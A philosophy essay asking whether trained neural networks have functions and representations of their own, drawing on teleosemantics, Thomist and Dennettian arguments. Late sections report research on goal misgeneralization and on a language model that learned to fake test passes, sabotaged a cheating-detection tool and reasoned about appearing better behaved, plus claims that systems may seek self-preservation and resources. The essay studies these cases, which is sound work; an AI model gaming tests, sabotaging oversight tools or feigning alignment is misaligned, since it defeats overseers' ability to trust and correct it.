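An induction head's function concerns tokens. It helps a model continue a text whether or not the people named in the text ever existed. Some philosophers think that training also gives language models functions that concern the world outside the text. If they are right, teleosemantics would allow a model's internal states to represent that world.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) test language models against several theories of representation and argue that the models meet the main conditions of each. They hold that training counts as the selective process that teleosemantic theories require. But they acknowledge an obvious reason for doubt, which is that training directly pushes a model to find plausible or pleasing continuations, but not to represent the truth.

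Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish proximate functions from ultimate ones. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on text. It may also have an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens. They think it can acquire such a function in the training that follows next-token prediction. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Internal states that help the model answer truthfully will persist because they carry information about the world. This argument allows for occasional mistakes.

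They make the same claim more cautiously about next-word prediction alone. Any situation can be described in many ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict more text with fewer resources than one that memorises sentences. Training will therefore tend to favour the model that tracks the situation.

Goldstein and Levinstein use the example of Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. They say this isn't conclusive, because the probe might have found a record of the moves in the model and itself learned the rules of Othello, in which case the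 model needn't represent the board. Other researchers therefore changed the model's internal activity so that one of the opponent's pieces became the model's own, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that fitted the altered board.

This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board, and training presumably kept that representation because it helped predict legal moves. It is weaker evidence of a function that extends beyond text. The position on an Othello board follows from the list of moves, unlike tomorrow's weather in Leeds, which doesn't follow from any text in that way. Tracking the board may therefore just be an efficient way to summarise the list. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, with fixed rules and clear standards of success, and expect next-word prediction to produce such functions only in limited domains.

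Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either stage of training gives a model's internal states functions that involve the world. He imagines a model trained on an artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. Such a model could presumably become just as good at predicting the next token. He takes this to show that next-token prediction doesn't supply functions that involve the world.

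His example shows that the procedure can fail to supply such a function, but not that it always fails. A frog's eye could also have evolved in a pond where nothing small and dark was edible, if snapping at small dark things had some other advantage. Its signals would then have had nothing to do with food, but that doesn't change what the signals of actual frogs are for. Whether a particular state has such a function depends on why training retained it, and with ordinary text, training may have retained it because it tracked something the writers were describing.

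Grindrod argues that next-word prediction accounts for most of what models can do, so it would be odd if later training, a relatively marginal adjustment, made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. This argument is now outdated. In a blog post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, and they treat it as their most straightforward case. Even if the adjustment were marginal, the argument wouldn't be decisive, because a small change can give something a new function if training keeps the change for a new reason.

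Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to the words a model writes, and he doesn't conclude that they are meaningless. People have kept repeating "rain" because it helps speakers and hearers to coordinate, so the word has a function from its history of use. He thinks a language model continues that history, unlike an ant that happens to trace "rain" in the sand, because training made the model sensitive to the reasons why people use the word where they do. On this view, the function that connects "rain" to the world belongs to the word, and the model's internal states needn't have such a function.

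### Selection for what?

Cojocariu (2023) raises a more recent objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, which responds to a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper despite its 2023 issue date. He accepts that training is a genuine form of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog whose eye misleads it goes hungry, so contact with flies determines which eyes persist. A language model's states, in contrast, persist if they help it produce adequate language. Human raters care about the facts, but the model receives only a score for a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the raters are in contact with the world and that the model's contact is only derived from theirs.

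Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum and "heavy" things are easier to lift. The model still suggests that they step outside for fresh air. It will change only when it learns from new text the settlers write. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world and not the world itself.

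The Mars example is a weaker objection than he thinks, at least to an etiological theory. When a laboratory frog keeps snapping at pellets, we don't infer that its eye was never for catching food. On such a theory, functions come from the past, so a model that learned about Earth could have states whose function is to carry information about Earth, even though they would be out of place on Mars.

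His point about raters is more serious. If most raters believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will prefer that answer, and training will favour the states that produce it. This suggests that training selects for agreement with the raters, and that truth matters only when the raters know it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that raters usually approve of answers because they are true, so truth is still part of the explanation. But then we have to choose which part of the explanation fixes the function, as we did with flies and small dark things in the frog case, and selection alone doesn't seem to settle the question in either case.

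The objection is also weaker where no rater judges the result. When a model is rewarded for writing programs that run correctly, the reward depends on what a computer does. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and the movements of a robot. Some of these systems' internal states last because they help the robot choose actions that change its surroundings in the required way. Cojocariu might answer that a robot still can't go hungry. That is a reason to doubt that the robot benefits from its functions, but a function can concern a cup on a table without benefiting the robot.

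*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of the argument, still claims that models without bodies or senses can meet both of its conditions, which are causal links to the world and the right history of selection. The case for this is strongest when something outside the text determines which outputs are rewarded. It is weakest for next-word prediction on ordinary prose, where a state may persist because it tracks the world or because it tracks how people usually write about it. Neither this weakness nor Cojocariu's objection affects functions like the induction head's.

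### Copied weights and lucky weights

Almost every network that people use is a copy. Engineers train a model on one set of machines, save its weights to a file and load the file onto others. If only the machines used in training could have functions, hardly any working network would have them.

Etiological theories can avoid this result. The copied weights are in the new machine because training retained the originals for what they did. Copying lengthens the causal chain, but the chain still includes the effects that gave the weights their function. Millikan's definition fits especially well, since it requires a thing to be a copy of something that performed the function. An induction head in the copy therefore has the function of copying tokens as soon as the file loads, even if nobody gives the model a prompt.

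Goals are a little harder, because Butlin says that his claims about agents concern particular systems at work, not the algorithms they carry out, and the machine that received the file has done no learning. On his view, a network that imitates a game player has no goal. But he can reasonably say that the copy has one, even if the two play identically, because reinforcement learning produced the copied weights on the basis of where the moves led, while the imitator's weights came from matching examples regardless of where each move led.

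Suppose a random number generator produces the same weights by chance. For a network with only a thousand weights, each stored in 16 bits, the odds are one in 2 to the power of 16,000, a number with more than 4,800 digits. The random network would label pictures or continue stories exactly as the trained one does. On Garson's theory and on Shea's, none of its parts would yet have a function, for the same reason that Swampman's heart wouldn't. Shea could allow the network to acquire functions if it later learned from feedback.

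Whether a network has functions depends less on whether its weights arose by chance than on whether they were kept by chance. Suppose that an engineer generates a million small networks at random, tests them all and keeps the best. She has not adjusted any weights, but she kept that network because it did better than the others. It meets even Garson's requirement, since the networks competed for one place. A network with identical weights that she generated and saved without testing would have no such history. Because the two files would be identical, finding out which network had functions would require knowing how the engineer chose each one.

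## Are functions still imposed when a designer chose the loss?

The people who train a network decide beforehand what counts as success, whereas nobody decided this for the heart. A Thomist can therefore accept that training resembles natural selection and still say that the ends it produces are imposed. Training keeps a feature because it has an effect that those people chose, so the feature serves their end.

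The engineers also choose the examples, decide when to stop training, throw away runs that went badly and decide whether anyone will use the result. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) proposes explaining even an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow as an intentional product, by stating which goals it serves and how well it achieves them. On this approach, people can know what a network is for without knowing anything about its weights.

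Designers' intentions may even explain how a network's sentences can be true. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a thermostat showing the right temperature displays a truth, even though it has no intentions, because its designers meant it to show the temperature. It argues that a chatbot's sentences can likewise be true because its designers built it to give true answers, and that an accidental duplicate would state no truths.

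Letting a system change its own standard wouldn't obviously free it from its designers. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes), once it has proved that the change is useful. But as Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, any new values must be provably better by the old ones. Each standard therefore has to satisfy the one before it, and a programmer wrote the first. Hegelich and colleagues want a system that constructs new purposes when its old ones run out, but their design includes a standing directive to do this, which somebody would have to write.

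The objection seems right about whole systems. A translation network is for translating because people wanted translations. But the objection may not apply to everything inside the network, because designers who choose a loss don't thereby choose the mechanisms that training produces to reduce it. For example, the loss for next-word prediction doesn't specify copying, yet training produced induction heads, which copy words from earlier in the text.

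### Parts that nobody specified

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) contrasts trained networks with Newton's mechanics, which physicists wrote down and could argue about. Nobody can point to the line of code by which a network recognises faces, because the features it uses formed during training. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) is more speculative. It suggests that a model trained only to complete text might have acquired the intermediate goal of working out what the writer was trying to get across, because that may be the easiest way to complete the text. It claims only that examining the algorithm can't rule this out.

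Whether such parts have imposed ends depends on how intentions give things functions. *Why functions are not special dispositions* describes intentional theories, on which a screwdriver has the function of driving screws because someone produced it with the plan that people would use it for that. The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed this into a theory in which, roughly, people who ascribe a function to an object must also believe that it has the relevant capacity and that the capacity helps the plan succeed.

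A requirement like this causes trouble for networks. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Clint Hurshman argues that the parts of opaque networks have no functions that derive from intentions. Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, reports the reason, which comes to this:

1. A part gets a function from the engineers' intentions only if they have beliefs about what that part does.
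2. Engineers have no such beliefs about the parts of an opaque network.
3. Those parts therefore have no functions of this kind.

An engineer who designs a bridge can say what each bolt is for. The engineers who train a language model can say what the model is for, but they usually can't say what a particular attention head does, and they couldn't have said before training.

If Hurshman is right, the designer's choice of loss doesn't impose functions on the parts, and the objection fails for them. But this doesn't show that the parts have functions from some other source. An etiological theorist will say that training gave the parts their functions. A Thomist can say that the parts only appear to have functions, like Tarzan's heap of vines.

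The argument also makes a part's function depend on when people learned what the part does. Before researchers identified induction heads, no engineer could have intended one to copy anything. If an engineer now shrinks a model and keeps a head because it copies, the engineer has the relevant belief, so the head would gain a function without changing. Artefacts do sometimes gain functions this way, odd as it sounds. For example, a stone becomes a paperweight when someone decides to use it as one.

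### Roman concrete

Iwan Williams, whose talk is listed in the July 2026 conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026), replies that people's intentions can give a component a function even if nobody thought about that component. On his account, a whole system has a "deployment function" to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. If a company runs a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's deployment function, even if training taught it only to predict the next word. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function.

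Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming those plates because that was how they served the Romans' purpose.

A case in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives him some support. A father and son, both named Samuel, share an e-mail account, and both get messages from their bank that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The general intentions of the programmers and staff are enough to determine which Samuel the message refers to.

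The comparison with concrete suits neural networks rather well, because the Romans didn't add the minerals. The minerals grew as the concrete reacted with water, much as induction heads form during training. But the example doesn't separate deployment from history as cleanly as Williams needs. Roman builders presumably kept using their recipe because the piers they built with it stayed up. If so, the minerals helped keep the recipe in use, and an etiological theory can give them the same function because of that history.

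A better test would be a single batch mixed from a randomly chosen recipe and used for a pier. Williams would say that its minerals had a function as soon as the pier was in use. That seems natural, but an etiological theorist who looked only at the recipe's history would have to deny it. The same applies to the network with lucky weights. Williams can assign functions to its parts as soon as someone uses it to translate letters.

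Williams's account has more difficulty with malfunction, although he counts its treatment of malfunction among its strengths. He says that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution to what the system is supposed to do. But his definition gives a function only to a component that does contribute. The induction head that copied the wrong token after engineers compressed the model no longer helps the chatbot by copying what followed "Mrs". By his definition, copying is therefore not its function, so the head can't be malfunctioning when it copies the wrong token. Cummins's account had the same problem with a heart that can't pump. Williams could say that the contribution is "characteristic" because the head made it before compression, or because the same head makes it in other copies of the model. He would then need either some history or a way to decide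 which parts of which systems count as similar.

Deployment functions also vary with the user. Suppose a safety tester runs the same chatbot to collect false answers. At least in her use, the system's function is to produce them, so a part that malfunctions for everyone else works properly for her. Williams can accept this, since a hammer can also be used as a doorstop. A heart's function doesn't change in this way when a butcher has a use for it.

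Designers also don't permanently fix a system's function. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes how business software and digital infrastructure drift from their original purposes as organisations find new uses for them. It argues that agentic AI systems, which can revise their goals and negotiate them with other agents, make it even harder to explain functions by designers' intentions alone. Much of this drift replaces one imposed end with another, because the new ends also come from people. A goal that a system revised by itself would be different, though a Thomist would ask what standard it used to revise the goal, as with the Gödel machine.

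Williams prefers deployment functions mainly because they suit researchers who study the internals of networks. These researchers usually want to predict a model's failures and make it more useful, and he argues that they therefore need to know how its parts contribute to its present tasks. Training may have favoured something else. His argument is fair for a chatbot that works as intended. But when a model is about to be used in a new situation, knowing what training favoured may be the best guide to how it will go wrong.

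On his reply to Hurshman, parts that nobody specified have functions, but those functions derive from what people want from the whole. If the parts have no other functions, then all their functions are imposed, which matters for the dispute with the Thomists. A critic who wants functions that don't depend on human wishes still needs the etiological theory, and has to show that the designer's choice of loss doesn't make those functions imposed too.

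### Functions that come from a producer

Millikan's theory already has a place for things that get their functions from whatever made them. A chameleon that settles on an unfamiliar leaf may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, so the pattern isn't a copy of anything selection preserved. It still has a function, which Millikan calls a derived proper function. Roughly, an item has the derived function of doing F if:

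- a device produced the item;
- in those circumstances, the device had the function of bringing about F;
- the device normally brings about F by producing items of this sort.

The machinery in a chameleon's skin has the function of hiding the animal by producing patterns that match the background. When the chameleon is on a particular leaf, the pattern its skin produces therefore has the function of matching that leaf.

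On Millikan's account, a network's weights have the derived function of lowering a loss, because engineers wrote the optimiser to produce weights that do so. The optimiser's function comes from the engineers' intentions, which come from brains whose functions evolved by natural selection. Millikan also allows a thing to have functions of its own, which can conflict with its derived ones.

A derived function needn't be imposed in the Thomist's sense. Nobody wanted the chameleon's pattern, for example, and the animal's own machinery produced it. A network's derived function does come from outside, because the optimiser is separate from the network and works to a standard that people set. On Millikan's theory, then, the Thomist is right that a network has functions from its makers, but wrong if he infers from this alone that it has no others.

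Fred Dretske drew a sharper line between what is made and what is learned. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he distinguished instruments, whose parts have the job of indicating things because we give them that job, from systems that have such functions independently of us. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and it controls the furnace because an engineer knew what the bending indicated and wired it up accordingly. Dretske contrasted this with a jay that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, vomits, and afterwards leaves similar butterflies alone. Some state of the jay's brain now controls what the bird eats because of what that state indicated, and no designer arranged the connection.

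This division treats anything artificial in a system as put there by a maker, and so not by the system's own learning. But engineers now make machines that learn. In AlexNet, training connected the panda pattern to its label, and no engineer picked out the pattern. By Dretske's test, the pattern's function is intrinsic, as in the jay, although the functions of the chips, labels and loss are imposed, as in the thermostat.

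A defender of the objection will answer that the jay's standard of success came from its own body, whereas AlexNet's came from people who labelled pictures. That difference is real, but the jay didn't choose to be sick after eating monarchs, any more than AlexNet chose its labels. Selection among earlier jays shaped its digestion, so its standard also originated outside it. The defender then has to explain why an end is imposed when its standard comes from people but not when it comes from selection.

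### A breeder's standard

Shepherds bred border collies from the dogs that worked sheep best, so the breed's habit of crouching and staring at sheep results from selection by a human standard. The habit nevertheless belongs to the dog. A young collie that has never seen a sheep will stalk ducks, bicycles and small children, whether or not anyone wants it to. So people can choose the standard for selection without being the source of every tendency it produces.

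Breeders selected the pug for a flat face because they liked the look of it, and the flat face makes it harder for the dog to breathe. If the face is for anything, it is for pleasing people. The collie's stare and the pug's face both came from a standard that people chose, but only the stare looks much like an end of the animal's own, partly because wolves already stalked their prey.

Shepherds strengthened a tendency that a living animal already had, and a Thomist can build a reply on this, as Feser did with corn. The shepherds wanted sheep in a pen, an imposed end that the dog needn't share. If people lost all interest in collies, the dogs would still eat, heal and raise puppies. A network starts with random weights, so its designer has no existing tendency to strengthen.

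This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. It allows that a chosen standard can shape a thing's own tendencies, provided the thing already has a nature. The objection to the network is then that it had no nature before training, not that a designer chose its loss. A Thomist would make the same objection to a network that had formed by accident in a swamp and was never trained.

### The sleeper and the robot

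Dennett also attacked this distinction, arguing that our own ends are as borrowed as any machine's. His essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), begins with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same size and shape. If the owners installed it there to collect quarter-balboas, the internal state that meant "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa". Accepting a quarter-balboa is an error in New York but correct in Panama, although the mechanism hasn't changed, because what the state means depends on what people are using the machine for.

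Most people would accept that about a vending machine. Dennett then asks the reader to imagine wanting to live until the twenty-fifth century. The only way is to sleep for some four hundred years in a refrigerated capsule, which needs energy and protection throughout. You decide to house the capsule in a robot that can move about, look for supplies and avoid danger. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to form its own plans. It may have to compete or cooperate with robots that other people have built for their own capsules. Its projects might eventually diverge from yours.

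If makers supply all of a machine's ends, then the robot's plans and purposes are only borrowed from the sleeper. But Richard Dawkins described animals, including humans, as survival machines for their genes. If he is right, we stand to our genes roughly as the robot stands to the sleeper. Dennett concludes that if the robot's purposes are derivative because it exists to preserve something else, so are ours. Since people plainly have purposes, he thinks derivation can't disqualify a machine from having them too.

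The Thomist can answer the comparison with genes by pointing out that the robot borrows its end from a sleeper who really does want to wake up, whereas genes don't want anything. By the standards of Feser's comparison with Searle, genes have at most as-if purposes, so nobody can borrow a purpose from them. A human being's lineage, like her parents, may explain why she has purposes without being their owner. Dennett would reply that natural selection is a designer without a mind, and that he doesn't believe in purposes that come from nowhere. He and the Thomist agree that selection has no intentions, but Dennett infers that nobody's purposes are original in the required sense, while the Thomist infers that human purposes must have another source.

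A Thomist might also accept Dennett's conclusion but doubt that it counts against his view. He already holds that ends can come from God and still be intrinsic, so he can't disqualify a machine just because its ends are derived. Dennett's argument is a greater threat to anyone who denies that machines have intrinsic ends simply because people designed them. It leaves Feser's question about substantial form unresolved, and Feser would still see the sleeper's robot, however resourceful, as an arrangement of parts.

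### The coin at the end of the level

Dennett's robot was imaginary, but researchers have since trained systems that pursue something other than what their designers intended. A well-known early case involves CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a player on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the player earned its reward by reaching the coin. They then tested the player on levels with the coin elsewhere. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies skilfully, but it generally ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the player missed it much less often.

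In another experiment from the same paper, the player had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, so the player did best by picking up every key. In the test levels, which had more keys than chests, the player kept collecting keys it didn't need, often before opening the remaining chests.

The networks in these experiments were tiny by present standards, but they are still counterexamples to the simplest version of the objection, that whatever training produces serves the designer's end. The designers wanted the player to get the coins, but it used the skills it learned in training to go past them.

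It is harder to say what end the player did have. Running to the right and getting the coin coincided throughout training, much as small dark moving things and flies do in a pond. Training favoured running to the right because it led to the coin. If we describe the player's function by what got its behaviour rewarded, as Millikan describes the frog's signal by what feeds the frog, its function was still to get the coin, and it failed in the test levels. If we describe the function by what the player responded to, it was to reach the end of the level, and the player succeeded. Only the second description gives the player a function different from the one its designers wanted. The player's behaviour in the test levels is consistent with both descriptions.

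Artefacts often depart from their designers' intentions. A smoke alarm is meant to warn of fires, but it responds to particles in the air, so it also goes off when someone burns toast. Nobody concludes that signalling burnt toast is the alarm's own end. The CoinRun player is more impressive because it overcomes obstacles on the way to the wrong place. Butlin could say that it has a goal its designers didn't choose, but a goal can be unintended even when people supplied all of the reward that produced it.

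### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking is a related problem, in which a system gets a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The reward itself is faulty because it counts some kind of cheating as success, whereas in CoinRun the reward was right but the training levels were misleading.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that learning to cheat led a language model to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave the model extra training on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks they knew were open to such cheating. One trick was to make a program stop early with a code that the testing software read as a pass. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same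 point it began to do worse on tests for quite different kinds of misbehaviour.

When the researchers asked the model to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. Neither behaviour had ever affected the model's reward. The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated nearly every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

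The researchers made the model likely to discover the tricks, so the figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. The effect of the instruction is the most interesting result for this dispute. The reward and the cheating were almost the same in both versions, yet the model's behaviour elsewhere differed a great deal. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and the instruction broke this connection by making the trick permissible. So the designers' standard of success didn't determine what training produced, even where they could describe that standard exactly.

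The theories of function give different verdicts on the parts involved.

| Part | What training kept it for | Its deployment function |
|---|---|---|
| An induction head in a chatbot that answers questions | Copying what followed an earlier token | The same, where copying helps to answer |
| Whatever drives the CoinRun player to the right, when the coin is elsewhere | Reaching the end of the level, or getting the coin there | None, if users want the coin |
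| Whatever makes a programming model fake a pass | Getting the reward | None, if users want working software |

Williams can say that the faking part contributes nothing to the model's purpose, as a frustrated user would. The etiological theory explains why the part is there and why it will probably fake the next test too, and it implies that the part is working properly when it cheats. Millikan's derived functions give a mixed result, because the part serves the optimiser's function of raising the reward but defeats the engineers' aim of getting working software.

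The Thomist has to say whether the imposed end is what the engineers intended or what the reward measured. If it is what they intended, cheating doesn't serve it. If it is what the reward measured, cheating serves it very well, but sabotaging the detection tool doesn't, since the reward never measured that. Either way, some of the model's behaviour doesn't serve the end people imposed. The Thomist can still deny that this behaviour has an intrinsic end. It may have no end, like the heap of vines, and words such as "sabotage" may suggest more purpose than there is.

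*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) urges similar caution about Grindrod's use of Millikan. Even if a model's words have the function of standing for things in the world, it remains open whether the model uses them intentionally. The same holds for sabotage, since a part of a model can have the function of defeating a test without the part or the model intending anything, just as a moth's markings can have the function of deceiving birds.

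### Necessity and accident

Fourie explains AI systems' unintended behaviour in Aristotelian terms, without attributing ends of their own to them. One of the two kinds of unintended behaviour he distinguishes follows from an imposed end, as the need for bricks follows from the decision to build a house. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, and Fourie thinks it can lead a system to preserve itself and acquire resources.

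The other kind is accidental. Aristotle describes a man who goes to the market on other business and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Both had a reason to be there, but neither went to meet the other. Fourie thinks something similar happens when a training set, a user's request and a fault in the infrastructure combine in a way nobody foresaw. Because nobody aims at the combination, he compares it to what Aristotle called spontaneity. This is a wider category than chance, which Aristotle confined to the sphere of purposive action.

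On this view, nothing in an artefact's nature holds it to its makers' purposes. A horse can't turn into a cow, but people can repurpose an artefact, and it can fail its makers while still working exactly as its structure dictates. A large AI system has ends at several levels. The training objective may differ from the company's reason for deploying the system, and both may differ from what the user wants. Fourie concludes that engineers can't remove unintended goals the way they would fix a bug. He recommends managing them, for example by shortening the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need to gather resources or preserve itself.

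The experiments fit his division only partly. Keys are necessary for opening chests, so hypothetical necessity explains why the player, given its reward, came to collect them. It doesn't explain why the player kept collecting keys when there was nothing left to open. To explain that, we have to describe how training gave the network a tendency that its imposed end no longer requires.

The CoinRun player looks more like an accident. The levels put the coin on the right, the reward depended on the coin, and nobody meant the two to combine into a habit of running past coins. But Aristotle held that chance outcomes are exceptions, and the player ran to the right in level after level. In Book II of the *Physics*, he used this point to defend natural ends. Front teeth regularly come up sharp and back teeth broad, he argued, so this can't be a coincidence and must be for the sake of something. Someone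 could make the same argument about a trained habit that appears as regularly.

A Thomist can deny that the game-playing network's habit of running to the right has an end, since Aristotle didn't think that everything regular has one. He says in the *Metaphysics* that an eclipse perhaps has none, although eclipses keep happening. A smoke alarm also goes off whenever someone burns toast. Regular behaviour needs a cause, but the structure of the alarm or the weights of the network can supply it. A critic can reply that the network has its habit because running to the right used to succeed, whereas no smoke alarm exists because earlier alarms announced burnt toast. The dispute then returns to whether a history of success is enough for an end.

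Fourie doesn't argue against the view that functions are still imposed when a designer chose the loss. He assumes that AI systems are artefacts and shows how unintended goals can arise in them, so a Thomist can use his account to consistently describe every surprising tendency in the experiments as either a consequence of an imposed end or a by-product with no end. An etiological theorist can describe the same behaviour, such as the player running past the coin, just as consistently by saying that training gave some parts functions that the engineers neither intended nor wanted.

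## Do families of AI models acquire functions by being copied?

The CoinRun player came from a single training run, but developers make most new AI models by changing existing ones. They drop the versions that people don't use. A trait can last through many generations because users like what it does, even if no developer chose it. Some philosophers think that ordinary artefacts, such as forks and plates, get their functions from this kind of history.

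### What Edison had in mind

When Thomas Edison built his phonograph in 1877, playing music was near the bottom of his list of uses. Eaton (2020) recounts in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that he thought first of dictation, talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying. But the public wanted music, and manufacturers, who tried discs of rubber, shellac and celluloid before vinyl, kept the designs that suited listening at home. If the inventor's intentions determined the phonograph's function, people who bought phonographs to hear songs would have been using them for something other than their function.

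Amie Thomasson's theory gives makers this sort of authority. On her view, something is a chair only if its maker intended to make a chair, largely succeeded, and had an idea of a chair that largely matched that of earlier makers. Whoever makes the first of a kind has no earlier makers to match, so she can't be wrong about what the kind is. In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki (2023) objects that users sometimes overrule makers. Suppose Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people who were hard of hearing. On an account like Thomasson's, every later device made to be the same type of thing would also be a hearing aid, regardless of what callers thought they were using it for.

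Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas give users a larger role. Their theory requires people to have beliefs about what an object can do. A designer works out a "use plan" for achieving some purpose with the object and explains it to users, who explain it to others. The object's function is the capacity that is supposed to make the plan work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* points out that this passing on of plans, which Houkes and Vermaas call "evolution", consists of people intentionally telling one another what the object is for.

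The philosopher Beth Preston relies much less on intentions. On her view, a plate's proper function is to hold food, since earlier plates held food and people kept making plates for that reason. This applies Millikan's theory of copies to plates. When a plate sits under a potted plant, that use is only a "system function", Preston's name for Cummins's causal-role function. Preston accepts that potters intend to make plates, but argues that they have this intention because they grew up in a society that already used plates, so the intentions and the plates are reproduced together.

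Eaton, who also defends a selection theory, shows that a thing's function doesn't have to be its most common use. She cites a survey that found people use only one in ten paper clips to hold papers together. Holding papers together is still the function of the other nine, because it explains why manufacturers keep making paper clips.

### Seedless grapes

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that we can separate artefacts from natural things at all. In *Seedless Grapes* (2007), he says that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artefactual functions at the same time. A fruit's biological function is normally to attract animals that scatter its seeds. Sperber argues that even a seedless grape has kept its biological function, because it attracts humans, who spread the plant by planting cuttings.

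VitisGen3's *Seedlessness in grapes* explains that such a cutting grows into a plant genetically identical to its parent, and that people have used the method for thousands of years. People take cuttings from a seedless vine because they like its fruit, and the new vines bear more of that fruit for them to enjoy. It would be arbitrary to call either pleasing people or multiplying the vine the real function and the other a side effect.

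Eaton uses dogs to connect organisms with tools. Breeders gave the basset hound long ears, she says, because they helped it trap the scent of small game. Hardly anyone in the United States now hunts with bassets, but breeders keep the ears long because buyers find them cute. The ears' function has changed without any change in the ears themselves. Like the pug's flat face, the long ears also cause problems no breeder wanted. They let in less air and get infected easily.

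A Thomist will say that the vine and the dog had ends of their own before anyone bred them, as teosinte did before it became corn. Plates and phonographs are therefore closer to AI models than vines and dogs are, since nobody thinks that plates and phonographs began with a nature. *How biological, cultural and intended functions combine* adds that even artefacts don't get all their functions from intentions, so it would be too quick to explain the functions of organisms by selection and those of machines by intention.

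### The first can opener

Prototypes are the standard difficulty for selection theories. Suppose someone has just built the first can opener, and it works. Most people would say that its function is already to open cans, even though nobody has copied it yet.

Thomasson can appeal to the inventor's intention, and Millikan can do much the same with her derived functions. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, repeats Thomasson's example of a new hunting tool that derives the function of getting nourishment from its inventor's desire for food.

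Preston rejects derived functions for artefacts because they reintroduce the maker's intentions. She says a working prototype of a can opener has a system function, and its copies acquire a proper function if people keep making them because they open cans. If the prototype doesn't work, it has neither function. Koslicki replies that we then have no grounds for calling it a bad can opener, or for assigning it to any other kind. That result seems tolerable for a single failed prototype.

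Amulets are a harder case for Preston. People have copied them for centuries to ward off evil spirits, but no amulet has ever done so, because there are no evil spirits. Under a theory that requires successful performance, warding off spirits can't be their function. Their function might instead be to reassure the wearer, which amulets may really do. Similarly, chatbot developers might copy a line of instructions from one product to the next because they believe it prevents errors, when it only makes them feel safer about releasing the product.

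The first model in a family is a prototype too. Suppose the first version of a customer-service chatbot happens to apologise a lot. On Preston's theory, the apologies have at most a system function in that version. If the company finds that they calm customers and builds its next three versions from this one for that reason, the apologies acquire a proper function in those versions. On a theory that counts training as selection, they could already have a function in the first version, if its training kept them for their effect.

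### What one model passes to another

A fork can't pass anything to the next fork, so people have to do the copying. The same is true of models, but developers can choose what to copy.

| How developers make the new model | What they take from the old one | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | All the weights | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, as a starting point for further training | Any weight, often only slightly |
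| Merging | Weights from two or more models, for instance by averaging them | The mixture |
| Distillation | The old model's outputs, which the new one learns to imitate | The size, the design and all the weights |
| Reusing a recipe | The architecture, the data or the training procedure | All the weights |

Copying a model's file duplicates its weights, while distillation trains a new model to imitate an older one's behavior without receiving its weights. Both could count as copying under Millikan's definition, which requires only that the later thing have certain features because the earlier one had them.

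Models can inherit traits in ways their developers don't expect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second model on these lists, which didn't mention owls, it named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. This generally happened only when the two models had started from the same or closely matched weights.

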